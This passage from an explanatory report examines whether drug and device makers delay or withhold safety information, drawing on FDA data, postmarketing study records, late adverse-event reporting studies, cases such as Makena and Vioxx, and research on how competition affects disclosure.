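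Without regulation, the firm in this model would launch immediately and never withdraw. The threat of withdrawal can make it test for longer before launch, because a product that starts with stronger evidence can stay on the market through more bad news. If testing is cheap enough, this threat delays launch more than lawsuits severe enough to make the firm withdraw at the same point. For products whose benefits go largely to people other than the firm, such as important medicines, Henry and colleagues recommend lower standards for both approval and withdrawal, so that firms don't give up on testing them.

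Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) argue in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* that a firm may deliberately make an approval more expensive to reverse, because a regulator that counts the cost of reversal will tolerate some harm to avoid it. They give the example of Facebook, which began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after regulators had approved the merger, making a break-up more expensive.

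Both models assume that a firm gets evidence about its approved product without having to look for it. But only a large trial is likely to reveal that a drug slightly raises the risk of a common illness, or that it doesn't work, and the firm usually has to pay for the trial.

### Studies that firms promised but did not finish

*Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019) describes research showing that drug makers seldom do further studies of a new drug for its first FDA-approved use unless the FDA requires them or the firm has committed to them. This need not mean that firms fear the results, since a firm that can already sell a drug for that use has little to gain from proving its value again.

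The FDA therefore often attaches studies to an approval. A *postmarketing requirement* is a study that the firm must do by law, and a *postmarketing commitment* is one that it agrees to in writing. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, tracked 85 such studies for the 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By 2013, firms had fulfilled 26 (31%) and submitted another 8 for review, which left 60% unfinished. These studies mattered because effectiveness trials had tested the 8 drugs with faster reviews on a median of only 104 patients, compared with 580 for the other 12.

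An unfinished study isn't necessarily late, since some studies need more than five years. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024 counts late studies separately, tracking 316 requirements that the agency set in fiscal 2018. By September 2024, firms had fulfilled 112 of them (35%) and submitted final reports on 19 more. The FDA had released firms from 64 (20%), for example because the study was no longer feasible. Another 75 (24%) were behind schedule, and the remaining 46 were in progress or not yet due to start. Firms also have to send yearly updates on their unfinished studies, but in fiscal 2024 they did not send 101 of the 750 updates due.

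In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) found that many studies of both drugs and devices were behind schedule or overdue.

One recent study is much more favourable to firms. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that researchers examined 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023 and found 88 safety or effectiveness trials that firms had taken on at approval. Firms had completed 76 of them (86%) by the end of 2023. But these trials are a small part of all postmarketing requirements, since the FDA has set an average of 299 a year since 2018, including animal and laboratory studies. Firms were also less open about safety, publishing results from 75% of the completed safety trials compared with 94% of the completed effectiveness trials.

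### Accelerated approval and Makena

A firm has the most to fear from a study that could end its approval. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a firm sell a drug for a serious condition based on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, and the firm must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, note that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Sales in the meantime can be large. They estimate that early access to cancer drugs for 90 such uses cost Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, an extra $20.1 billion. About 17% of the patients received a drug for a use that later lost its approval.

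Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long the process can take. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011. In a trial of 463 women who had already had one premature baby, 37% of those given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. The confirmatory trial had to show that babies were healthier as a result. It began in 2009, enrolled about 1,700 women and finished in 2018.

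In March 2019 the maker, AMAG, announced that the trial had failed. Births before 35 weeks were about as common with the drug (11.0%) as with the placebo (11.5%), and the babies were no healthier. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, held two years later, and argued that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it and four years after the announcement.

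AMAG finished the trial, published the unfavorable result and kept selling the drug while contesting its withdrawal. A firm in this position can legally keep selling during a slow withdrawal process, which can be worth as much to it as concealing the result.

The trial's slow progress also had an innocent explanation. Once a drug is on sale, patients can get it from their own doctors, so few want to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. The trial recruited mostly in Russia and Ukraine, where Makena was not on the market. Recruitment is likely to be hardest for popular drugs, so trials could run later for drugs with more valuable approvals even if no firm delayed one on purpose.

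### The 2022 reform and the newest figures

A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and requires firms to report on the trial's progress about every 180 days. The law also shortened the withdrawal process, which *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes as previously lengthy and legally constrained. Firms can still appeal, but on a faster timetable.

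The FDA has continued to withdraw approvals after failed trials. In September 2026 it ended the accelerated approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival. But the drug keeps its approval as a maintenance treatment (Attobrah 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*), so the maker can still sell it.

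The FDA's report shows how many required studies were still open in September 2024 and how many had fallen behind their original schedules.

| Type of required study | Open | Behind schedule or stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Safety studies | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| All, including 18 for drugs approved on animal data | 1,636 | 489 (30%) |

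A study counts as late in these figures even if the FDA has agreed to give the firm more time, except for some extensions to studies in children, and this makes firms look worse. But more than a third of the open studies were not yet due to start, which makes firms look better because those studies had not had a chance to fall behind.

Confirmatory trials were late least often, and studies in children were late most often. If fear of bad news caused most delays, confirmatory trials should have been late most often, because a firm can lose its approval if one fails. Studies in children are hard to recruit for whatever the firm hopes to find, which suggests that practical difficulties explain many of the delays. But a firm can also lose its approval by not finishing a confirmatory trial, so it has a reason to finish even one it expects to fail. For most safety studies, delay doesn't automatically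 lead to the loss of approval, so a firm that would rather not know the answer has more room to be slow.

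## How often, and how late, do drug and device makers report what they know?

A firm that starts no new studies still hears about injuries from hospitals, doctors and patients, and the law gives it a fixed time to report those injuries. Researchers can measure how often firms miss the deadline by comparing the dates on their reports.

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined the timing of every initial report that manufacturers sent to MAUDE, the FDA's device database, between September 2019 and December 2022. The 4,432,548 reports came from 3,028 manufacturers and covered about 2.9 million malfunctions, 1.6 million injuries and 13,587 deaths. The researchers counted a report as late if it took more than 30 days.

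| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date is missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Manufacturers can be shown to have missed the deadline on 600,497 reports, 13.5% of the total, or 16% of those with usable dates. Two thirds of these late reports took more than 180 days. BMJ Group's press release for the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, and some news stories said that almost a third of reports were late, but those figures include the reports without usable dates.

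Manufacturers may have missed somewhat more deadlines, even among the dated reports. They must report the most urgent events within five working days, but MedTech Dive, a trade news site, notes that MAUDE doesn't show which events those are.

Three manufacturers filed 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%), according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). Medical Device Network reports that 13 devices accounted for 50.4% of late reports, with infusion pumps, insulin pumps and glucose monitors among those with the most.

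But many other manufacturers were late too. Manufacturers filed an average of 23.4% of their reports late, counting each manufacturer equally. This is well above the late share of all reports combined, so manufacturers that file few reports must, on average, be late more often than those that file many.

Reports on the riskiest devices, class III, were late most often. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on class III devices, which generally need premarket approval, were late, compared with 6.9% of those on class I devices, most of which don't need 510(k) clearance. We would expect this pattern if costly approvals made firms slow to report. However, class III devices include implants and other complicated products whose failures may take longer to investigate, and a few very large batches of late reports could explain much of the gap.

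### Late reports on drugs

The best figures for drugs cover January 2004 to June 2014, and there appear to be no comparable ones for later years. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) studied more than 1.6 million initial reports that drug makers sent to the FDA in that period. All of them concerned reactions that were both serious and unexpected, which firms must report within 15 days. Firms filed 160,383 of these reports (9.94%) late.

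The next table compares the two studies. The device percentages are minimums because reports without usable dates are counted as not late.

| Share of reports | Devices, 2019–2022 | Drugs, 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Late, among deaths | 7.4% | 11.7% |
| Late, among other events | 13.6% | 9.3% |

Late drug reports usually had shorter delays than late device reports. About half arrived within 90 days and a quarter took more than 180, according to *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* in Psychiatric News. Drug makers were late more often with deaths than with other events, while device makers were late about half as often with deaths as with other events.

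### Why reports come late

Andrews (2015) explains in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* that the FDA wants the raw information about a death quickly. It doesn't ask the drug maker to judge whether the drug caused the death or whether the doctor's account is accurate. Ma and colleagues suggested that drug makers might spend extra time verifying reports of deaths, but the rules don't give them that time.

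Verification could still explain why reports of deaths are late more often for drugs than for devices. A three-week check would miss the 15-day deadline for drugs but not the 30-day deadline for devices. Verification is a poor explanation for delays of several months, though, and Andrews reports that the longer a drug report was overdue, the more likely it was to involve a death.

Poor record-keeping seems to explain many of the late device reports. A spokesperson for Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that the late reports in the study followed an inspection in March 2020, after which the company went back through 2 million service records dating from 2018. He said the reports came from those records, not from complaints the company had held back. If so, technicians had recorded the events, but nobody had recognised that the firm should report them.

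This case also shows a problem with using late reports to measure honesty. Becton Dickinson has the worst record in the study partly because it searched its old files and reported what it found. If it had not searched, the events would be missing from MAUDE and its record would look better.

Late reports also tend to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for roughly 42,000 late reports, or 7% of the total. Its maker filed other reports on time throughout the period, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device, Schneider reports. The firm may have held the reports until it was ready to announce the recall, or the investigation that led to the recall may have shown that thousands of old complaints were reportable after all. Everhart said the bunching suggests manufacturers are holding back information, "maybe not in a nefarious way" (Association of Health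 Care Journalists, *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025).

Some delays are probably deliberate. The FDA has sent drug makers warning letters accusing them of changing the date on which they first heard of an event, or of downgrading serious events to avoid the deadline. But a firm can have a reason to report late even without a valuable approval to protect. Rita Redberg, then the editor of the journal that published the drug study, said the FDA had taken no disciplinary action over late reports, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. If firms aren't penalized for missing deadlines, they may not hire enough people to meet them.

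Weak enforcement and poor systems together could therefore produce most of what these studies found. Neither study can show what share of late reports firms delayed on purpose, because the databases contain dates but don't record the reasons for delays.

### Deaths filed under milder categories

A report can also arrive on time but in the wrong category. Anyone filing a device report must classify it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The FDA requires the death category if the device may have contributed to a patient's death or if the cause of death is unknown.

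*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani and colleagues, 2021) checked how often reports broke this rule. The researchers used software to search MAUDE reports from 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient expired". They found 290,141 reports of a death or serious injury, of which 151,145 were already in the death category. They read a random sample of 1,000 of the others. In 23% of these, the patient had died, according to the written description.

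Applying that share to all the reports outside the death category gives an estimate of about 31,552 misclassified deaths, or 17% of all the deaths the researchers identified. People often confuse the 23% figure with this 17%. For example, *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites the research as showing that nearly a quarter of device-related deaths were in the wrong category.

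Even 17% may overestimate how often makers broke the rules. If a patient's pacemaker wire breaks and she later dies of cancer, the maker can properly class the event as a malfunction, even though the description mentions her death. The FDA responded to the study with a similar point, telling MedTech Dive that analysts need to consider the context in which the word "death" appears.

A report's category affects how closely the FDA looks at it. Lalani and colleagues wrote that the agency routinely reviews every report in the death category but not every report in the others. The FDA said it reviews every report in all categories. By 2021, manufacturers and others were filing about 150,000 device reports a month, more than twice as many as in 2014, so a death in the malfunction category could easily get less attention. The study didn't establish why the reports were miscategorized.

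### Events that never reach the FDA

All these figures omit events that nobody reported, which is their largest gap. As a result, a firm that files half its reports late looks worse in the data than one that files none.

We can occasionally compare what a firm knew with what the FDA received. Between 2002 and 2013, 32,000 women reported problems with Essure, a permanent birth-control implant, to its manufacturer. The FDA received 1,023 reports, about 3% as many. Some of the complaints may have been too minor to require a report, so this very large gap is not an exact measure of underreporting.

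Inspections can uncover other cases. In 2023 an FDA inspector visiting the maker of a warming blanket for hypothermia patients learned that some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin. The maker had reported none of these burns and had no proper procedure for reporting them. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the maker began a recall that December.

Many events go unreported because the firm never hears of them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals about medical devices. About 45% said they had encountered an adverse event, but only 17% said they had ever reported one. Official reports cover about 0.5% of adverse events involving devices, according to one estimate from Australia. These gaps reduce what the regulator knows, but the firm isn't to blame for them unless it discourages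 people from complaining.

Doctors and patients also take a long time to report. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from the start of a reaction until the FDA received a report. For newly discovered reactions to three drugs, the median delay was between 173 and 328 days when the reaction began before the FDA issued a warning about it, and between 16 and 87 days when it began afterwards. Some of this difference may arise because there was less time for late reports of the later reactions to reach the data. Most of the delay probably came before the firms knew about the reactions, since drug makers sent about 90% of their urgent reports within 15 days of hearing about the event.

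### From a report to a recall

Users benefit only if somebody acts on the reports. *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* (Kim, 2023) studies whether drug makers take longer to recall their products when they are under pressure to produce good short-term results. Kim argues that because adverse event reports are public, outsiders can know that managers have received the bad news. This would avoid the usual difficulty of telling whether a silent firm is withholding bad news or is unaware of it.

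Kim combined adverse event reports from January 2012 to September 2017 with the FDA's records of drug recalls. For each drug and firm, the clock started with the first adverse event report and stopped when the firm began a recall. Kim identified firms under short-term pressure in three ways:

- They often met or beat analysts' profit forecasts by no more than two cents a share.
- Their five largest institutional investors held an unusually small part of the shares, so no big investor had much reason to study the firm's long-term plans.
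- They often bought back shares when they would otherwise have narrowly missed a profit target.

On each measure, Kim compared the quarter of firms under the most pressure with the rest. Among firms selling the same drug, those under the most pressure were 48% to 77.5% less likely to start a recall at any given time. They also had 10% to 48% more adverse event reports per drug, which Kim attributes to patients still taking drugs the firms should have recalled. In the 60 days after a recall, shares in the slowest fifth of firms did about 13 percentage points worse than shares in the fastest fifth.

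These are large effects, but an adverse event report often gives a firm no reason to recall anything. A drug recall usually removes a faulty batch, while firms usually respond to a newly discovered side effect by changing the label. In Kim's own example, Bristol-Myers Squibb recalled some bottles of Eliquis, a drug that prevents blood clots, in 2017 after a customer found 2.5 mg tablets in a bottle labelled 5 mg. The recall was unrelated to the thousands of reported side effects, and the firm added a newly identified risk to the label in 2021 without a recall.

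The time from the first report to a recall may therefore measure how often a firm makes manufacturing mistakes. A firm that never made mistakes such as mislabeling a bottle would have no recalls for them, so it would appear to delay indefinitely. Recalls were also very rare in the data. On the first measure of pressure, a firm's estimated chance of recalling a given drug within about five years was roughly 0.16% if it was under pressure and 0.28% if it was not.

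The extra adverse event reports are weak evidence too. A firm that sells more of a drug will receive more reports about it, and the controls that Kim lists don't include each firm's sales of the drug. The study also leaves out drugs with a single seller, whose approvals tend to be the most valuable. At most, it supports the idea that managers with short horizons delay disclosing bad news. It can't show whether a valuable approval has the same effect.

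### Vioxx and the late warning

For side effects, the time it takes to change the label is a better measure of delay. Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999 and was soon earning more than $2 billion a year. The warning about its heart risks took about two years:

- **March 2000:** Merck received the results of VIGOR, a trial comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but by the final count 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen.
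- **February 2001:** A committee of outside experts advised the FDA to put the heart results on the label.
- **April 2002:** The label changed.
- **September 2004:** Merck withdrew Vioxx after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

Merck announced the results of the VIGOR trial in 2000 and sent the data to the FDA that summer. But it told doctors that naproxen had probably protected patients' hearts, not that Vioxx had harmed them. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show which explanation was right. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter for playing down the heart risk in its marketing.

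The journal article about VIGOR also left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Its authors later said these happened after the planned cut-off date. Merck had told the FDA about them before the article appeared, so for a time the regulator had more complete information than doctors who relied on the article. The trial that settled the dispute in 2004 was designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, not to measure its effect on the heart.

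The FDA was responsible for part of the delay. It had the VIGOR data by mid-2000, but the label didn't change until 14 months after the agency's advisers recommended the change. The FDA couldn't order new wording at the time, so it had to negotiate with Merck. The heart results went in the "precautions" section, which was less prominent than the section for warnings. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety changes to labels.

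Later accounts often don't distinguish the FDA's role from the manufacturer's. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* lists Vioxx among products whose dangers either the FDA overlooked or the maker hid, without specifying which. It adds that the makers of four drugs, including Vioxx, paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to inform the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. However, Merck's guilty plea in 2011 was for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. A separate civil settlement covered allegations that Merck had misled doctors about the drug's heart safety.

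Vioxx is therefore a better example of a firm interpreting bad news favourably than of a firm keeping it from the regulator. Sales of more than $2 billion a year gave Merck a strong reason to do so, but most of this money would have been at stake for any popular drug, whatever its approval had cost.

### Delays at the FDA

*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the FDA handles recalls. Two senators had asked for the audit after Philips recalled millions of breathing machines. The FDA oversaw 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers started all of them voluntarily, one at the FDA's formal request. The agency has had the power to force a device recall since 1990 but has used it only four times, most recently in 1992.

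Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96% of the recalls, and the FDA found it in almost all the rest. Firms do act on many flaws that the regulator hasn't noticed. But the figure doesn't show how many flaws they found and did nothing about, and it is high partly because the FDA can find few problems without them.

The FDA aims to close a recall within three months after the manufacturer completes it, once officials have checked that the company made all reasonable efforts to remove or repair the devices. It missed this target 74% of the time, compared with 51% in an earlier audit covering 2005 to 2009. For the most serious recalls, closure took an average of 263 working days. This delay is less harmful than a late warning, because users should already have heard about the problem. It is more worrying that staff shortages often kept FDA officials from reading manufacturers' progress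 reports or visiting hospitals and other customers to check that they had received the recall notice.

The FDA also has limited control over how a manufacturer carries out a voluntary recall. In one case, the agency wanted a public announcement and the manufacturer refused. The FDA can issue its own safety communication in such cases, but some groups GAO interviewed said conflicting messages confuse doctors and patients. In another case, a manufacturer proposed changing a device's instructions, but the FDA thought the device should be removed. The manufacturer agreed to remove it after several teleconferences.

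GAO recommended that the government work out how many staff the FDA needs for recalls and whether the agency needs power over manufacturers' recall plans. Both were still open in May 2026. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the FDA from filling three new recall posts, and the government laid off about 180 employees of the agency's device centre that February, although it later reinstated some of them.

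The FDA has become faster at telling the public about dangerous devices. It used to wait until it had formally classified a recall. For the most dangerous recalls, classification took an average of 45 working days in 2020 and 32 in 2024. In November 2024, the agency began issuing "early alerts" before classification for five groups of devices, including heart devices. FDA's *What is an Early Alert?* explains that the agency extended the alerts to all potentially high-risk device problems on September 29, 2025.

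MedTech Dive compared two cases involving the manufacturer Medline. Before the new system, nearly four months passed between Medline's letter to customers and the FDA's recall notice. Under the new system, the FDA published an alert 14 days after Medline sent a letter about a different product.

Faster publicity could in theory make firms more reluctant to disclose defects, as in the model of carmakers who hide them to avoid a public investigation. Early alerts probably carry less of this risk, because the manufacturer has usually written to its customers already and the alert mainly spreads the news further. For the same reason, early alerts can't shorten the time a manufacturer takes to decide that its device needs a recall.

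## Do firms with stronger market positions disclose less?

Many drug and device makers report late, but that alone doesn't show that they do so because their approvals are valuable. If that were the reason, firms with a strong market position should disclose less than firms with many rivals. The closest studies often find the reverse, with drug makers disclosing less when they face more competition. However, these studies look at public disclosure or recalls, and none measures how quickly a firm tells the regulator about a flaw that could threaten its approval.

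### What a warning or a recall costs

*Unpacking the effects of adverse regulatory events* (Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee, 2021) estimates how much demand a drug loses when its safety label changes. It uses data on all drugs sold in the United States and Britain, and applies difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Demand fell by an average of 16.9% within two years of a label change, the same figure Yan (2018) reported in a doctoral dissertation. The fall was 15.6% for the mildest changes and 36.3% for the most severe.

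These figures give a rough idea of d, the share of an approval's value that a firm loses by disclosing a flaw. Under the rule for when hiding pays, a firm with a very valuable approval discloses if pc is greater than d. Suppose the approval's value falls in proportion to demand, and exposure would destroy 80% of that value (c = 0.8). The firm would then disclose a flaw that leads to an average label change only if the chance of exposure were above about 21%, and one that leads to the most severe kind of change only if it were above about 45%. These thresholds are rough because a fall in demand over two years is not the same as a fall in lifetime profit.

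Higgins and colleagues estimated that a change to a drug's label reduced the firm's market value by $569 million to $882 million on average, while the drug lost only $186 million in revenue over the rest of its patent life. They attribute the remaining $383 million to $696 million to a decline in the firm's future innovation. But they calculated this part by subtraction, so it could also include expected lawsuits or damage to the firm's other products.

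Rivals gain some of the lost customers. Higgins and colleagues found that demand fell by only 4.7% after allowing for patients who switched to other drugs, and they interpret this remaining drop as patients who stopped treatment. They also cite research showing that when a drug gets a boxed warning, its competitors send more sales representatives to doctors. A drug with no close substitute has more profit at stake, but its patients have fewer alternatives, so it might lose a smaller share of its sales. A strong market position could therefore make disclosure more or less costly. Higgins and colleagues report that their results hold at different levels of competition, which suggests that drugs with few rivals lose sales too.

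Recalls are also expensive. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), a preliminary draft, examined 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods between 2006 and 2010. Recalling firms lost an average of 1.72% of their market value, or about $286 million, in the days around the announcement. Their sales then fell compared with those of similar firms, and they spent more on advertising. Firms that had invested more in their brands lost less, so a well-known firm may find it easier to admit a flaw.

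All these averages come from flaws that became public, so they may understate the cost of disclosing a typical flaw.

### When a rival's drug wins approval

The best evidence on competition and disclosure comes from clinical trials. Kao's *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (2025) found that the approval of a competitor's drug made firms 13% less likely to report their trial results. An earlier draft, *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (2022), reported the effect as a fall of 5.3 percentage points from a base of 41%.

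Firms must post the results of most trials on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. The FDA can fine them $10,000 a day if they don't, but it didn't send its first notice of non-compliance until April 2021. It had collected no fines when UCLA Anderson Review published *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored*, so firms have had considerable freedom to decide whether to comply.

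The draft describes how Kao tested the effect of a rival's approval:

1. She collected mid-stage and late-stage trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019, and sorted them by disease.
2. She checked whether each sponsor had posted results within two years of the trial's end.
3. She identified when the FDA first approved an important competing drug for each disease. She counted only drugs with priority review, a faster process for drugs that may be significantly better than existing treatments.
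4. She compared company trials that began after such an approval with trials in diseases that had not yet had one.

Firms can't predict exactly when a rival will win approval, because priority reviews varied widely in length, averaging 226 days. Before the approvals, reporting rates followed similar trends in both groups. Both facts make it more likely that the approvals caused the later difference in reporting. Firms that did report also took longer to do so after a rival's approval. Kao estimated that without the effect of competition, firms would have posted the results of another 1,374 trials.

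Reporting fell by a similar amount for drugs that advanced to the next stage of development and drugs that didn't, which suggests that firms were not hiding mainly their failures. Kao's explanation is that trial results help competitors. For example, after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer halted trials of its similar drug, Celebrex, and studied its safety instead. Pfizer could have done this sooner if it had known about the danger earlier. Firms also delay reporting results to protect future patents, since a rival can argue that an invention was not new if the firm published the evidence before applying.

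These findings suggest that competition can make firms more secretive. We would expect the opposite if the strongest firms hid the most. But withholding a trial result is only partly like hiding a flaw found after approval. Many of the trials tested drugs that the FDA had not approved, and many found nothing wrong. More importantly, the registry is public, so a firm may withhold results to avoid helping its rivals. That reason doesn't apply to reporting a flaw to a regulator that keeps the report confidential.

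Findings on speed conflict. Rathee, Malik and Salandra (2025), in *Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures*, also studied drug companies' reports on ClinicalTrials.gov and found that firms facing intense competition posted results sooner. However, these firms made more changes to the stated objectives of their trials and were more likely to link to scientific articles with a positive tone. Changing an objective can make a disappointing trial look successful, so a prompt report may not be honest.

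### Competition and drug recalls

*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) examines how competition affects recalls of drugs with manufacturing faults. The study covered 939 recalls by 64 firms between 2002 and 2014, according to a University of Notre Dame summary, *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018). It measured competition using the FDA's list of approved drugs, which includes generics. A generic maker only has to show that its drug is equivalent to the original, without repeating the original maker's trials, so its approval is cheap to obtain and keeps few rivals out.

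The number of recalls depends on how many faulty products a firm makes and how readily it recalls them. A firm that recalls five of its ten faulty products has the same number of recalls as a firm that has only five and recalls them all. Ball and colleagues tried to separate the two factors by looking at how much choice managers had. Managers have little choice about a class I or class II recall, because the fault could harm patients, but more about a class III recall, which might involve a minor labelling mistake.

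Serious recalls were more common where competition was greater, and minor recalls were less common. If competition only made manufacturing worse, we would expect both kinds to increase. Ball and colleagues think competition leads firms to relax their quality standards, and the lower number of minor recalls suggests managers may also be ignoring problems when they can. But this is a correlation, and firms under pressure to cut costs might just make different kinds of mistakes.

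Even if managers are ignoring minor faults, this is weak evidence of how they treat flaws that threaten an approval. A firm can usually solve a manufacturing problem by recalling the affected batch and fixing the production line, and then keep selling the drug, but it can't do this if the drug itself causes heart attacks. Managers seem most likely to ignore the least dangerous faults, which pose little risk to the firm whether they are ignored or not.

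The draft by Kini and colleagues points the other way. Across several industries, they found that firms with a larger market share were more likely to have a recall. They suggest that market power allows firms to let quality slip, but large firms may also be more willing to recall a faulty product. The published version, *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (2017), focuses on debt instead. Firms with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress had more recalls, and more severe ones.

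The regulator issues warning letters, so they depend less on a firm's willingness to disclose. *Do Firms Skimp on Quality in Competitive Markets* (2019), a conference paper using data from 1999 to 2017, reports that generic manufacturers received more warning letters than makers of brand-name drugs. Its explanation, like the argument about valuable bank charters, is that a firm with low profits has less to lose if penalties force it out of the market. The number of letters also depends on how closely the regulator looks, and it jumped when monitoring of foreign factories increased. The result supports the idea that a profitable market position makes firms more careful about manufacturing, but it doesn't show that they are more honest about the flaws they find.

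### Six million reports that the public couldn't see

The FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme let device makers file quarterly summaries that the agency could see but the public and rival firms could not. The FDA announced the programme in July 1997 in a letter to makers of 12 kinds of device. According to Cunningham and Kao, it started in 1999 and was meant to reduce paperwork for the firms and the agency as the number of reports grew. The FDA created the database of summaries without public notice or a formal regulation. The FDA said it left the summaries out of MAUDE because their format was incompatible.

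The programme's 6 million reports covered only 102 kinds of device, compared with more than 4,000 in MAUDE. Deaths were less common and serious injuries more common in these reports than in MAUDE. Their release in June 2019 greatly increased the number of known events for surgical staplers and dental implants, but increased it much less for pacemakers.

Cunningham and Kao used the release to study how firms respond when bad news about their products becomes public. They compared applications for new devices before and after the release, both in markets the programme had covered and in other markets. Applications fell by 19% in the covered markets.

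There are two likely explanations for this fall. Firms may have become less interested in developing devices once they could no longer hide bad news about them from customers. Or they may have learned from their competitors' reports that a type of device was riskier than they had thought. Cunningham and Kao found more support for learning about competitors:

- Firms had begun to lose the ability to withhold reports before 2019, as the FDA wound the programme down, but applications fell only after the full release.
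- Firms cut their applications in response to events involving competitors' devices.
- Applications also fell for technologically similar devices that the programme had never covered. Cunningham and Kao identified these through the older devices that firms cite when they apply for 510(k) clearance.

Firms also changed what they developed. Those that already had approvals in the programme's markets, and so were more likely to have known about the secret reports, moved research to other markets. Firms without such approvals, which were more likely to be surprised, introduced more novel, safer and higher-quality devices. Fewer firms developed devices for the exposed markets, mostly because established firms left.

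This evidence suggests that being able to hide bad news from the public was not the main reason firms invested in these markets. But Cunningham and Kao measured applications for new devices, not the reporting of flaws in old ones. Secrecy may still have made firms more willing to tell the FDA about injuries. We can't tell from the 6 million reports, because we don't know how many the firms would have filed if the public could have read them.

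Researchers could check whether reports about these devices fell after the programme closed, relative to reports about other devices. But a fall might be due to the extra work of writing individual reports, which the programme had spared firms, rather than to publicity.

### How to test the question directly

None of these studies compares how quickly firms report similar flaws in products whose approvals differ in value. Higgins and colleagues point out that the FDA works out the details of a new drug label privately with the manufacturer, which has a reason to delay. They say the extent of such delay is unknown.

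A direct test could use the end of a drug's exclusivity period, when its approval stops keeping certain rivals out. It would work best for drugs whose patents had already expired, because the approval advantage would then be easier to separate from patent protection. Drugs for rare diseases, with their seven-year exclusivity, are one possibility. Researchers would need to:

1. find the earliest date on which insurance records or other outside data showed a new danger
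2. measure how long the firm then took to report the danger to the FDA or propose a label change
3. compare delays before and after exclusivity ended
4. make the same comparison over the same period for similar drugs that kept their exclusivity.

Suppose the average delay in disclosing flaws fell from 14 months to 9 for drugs that lost exclusivity, and from 13 months to 12 for drugs that kept it. Losing exclusivity would then seem to have shortened the delay by about four months, which would suggest that the approval advantage had made firms slower to disclose. If delays grew instead, the advantage may have made firms quicker to disclose.

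Some of the data already exists. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, used FDA records to identify safety-related label changes, including new warnings about side effects and drug interactions. It is harder to establish when the firm could have known about each danger. Comparing the number of label changes before and after exclusivity ended would be misleading, because older drugs tend to have fewer undiscovered risks.

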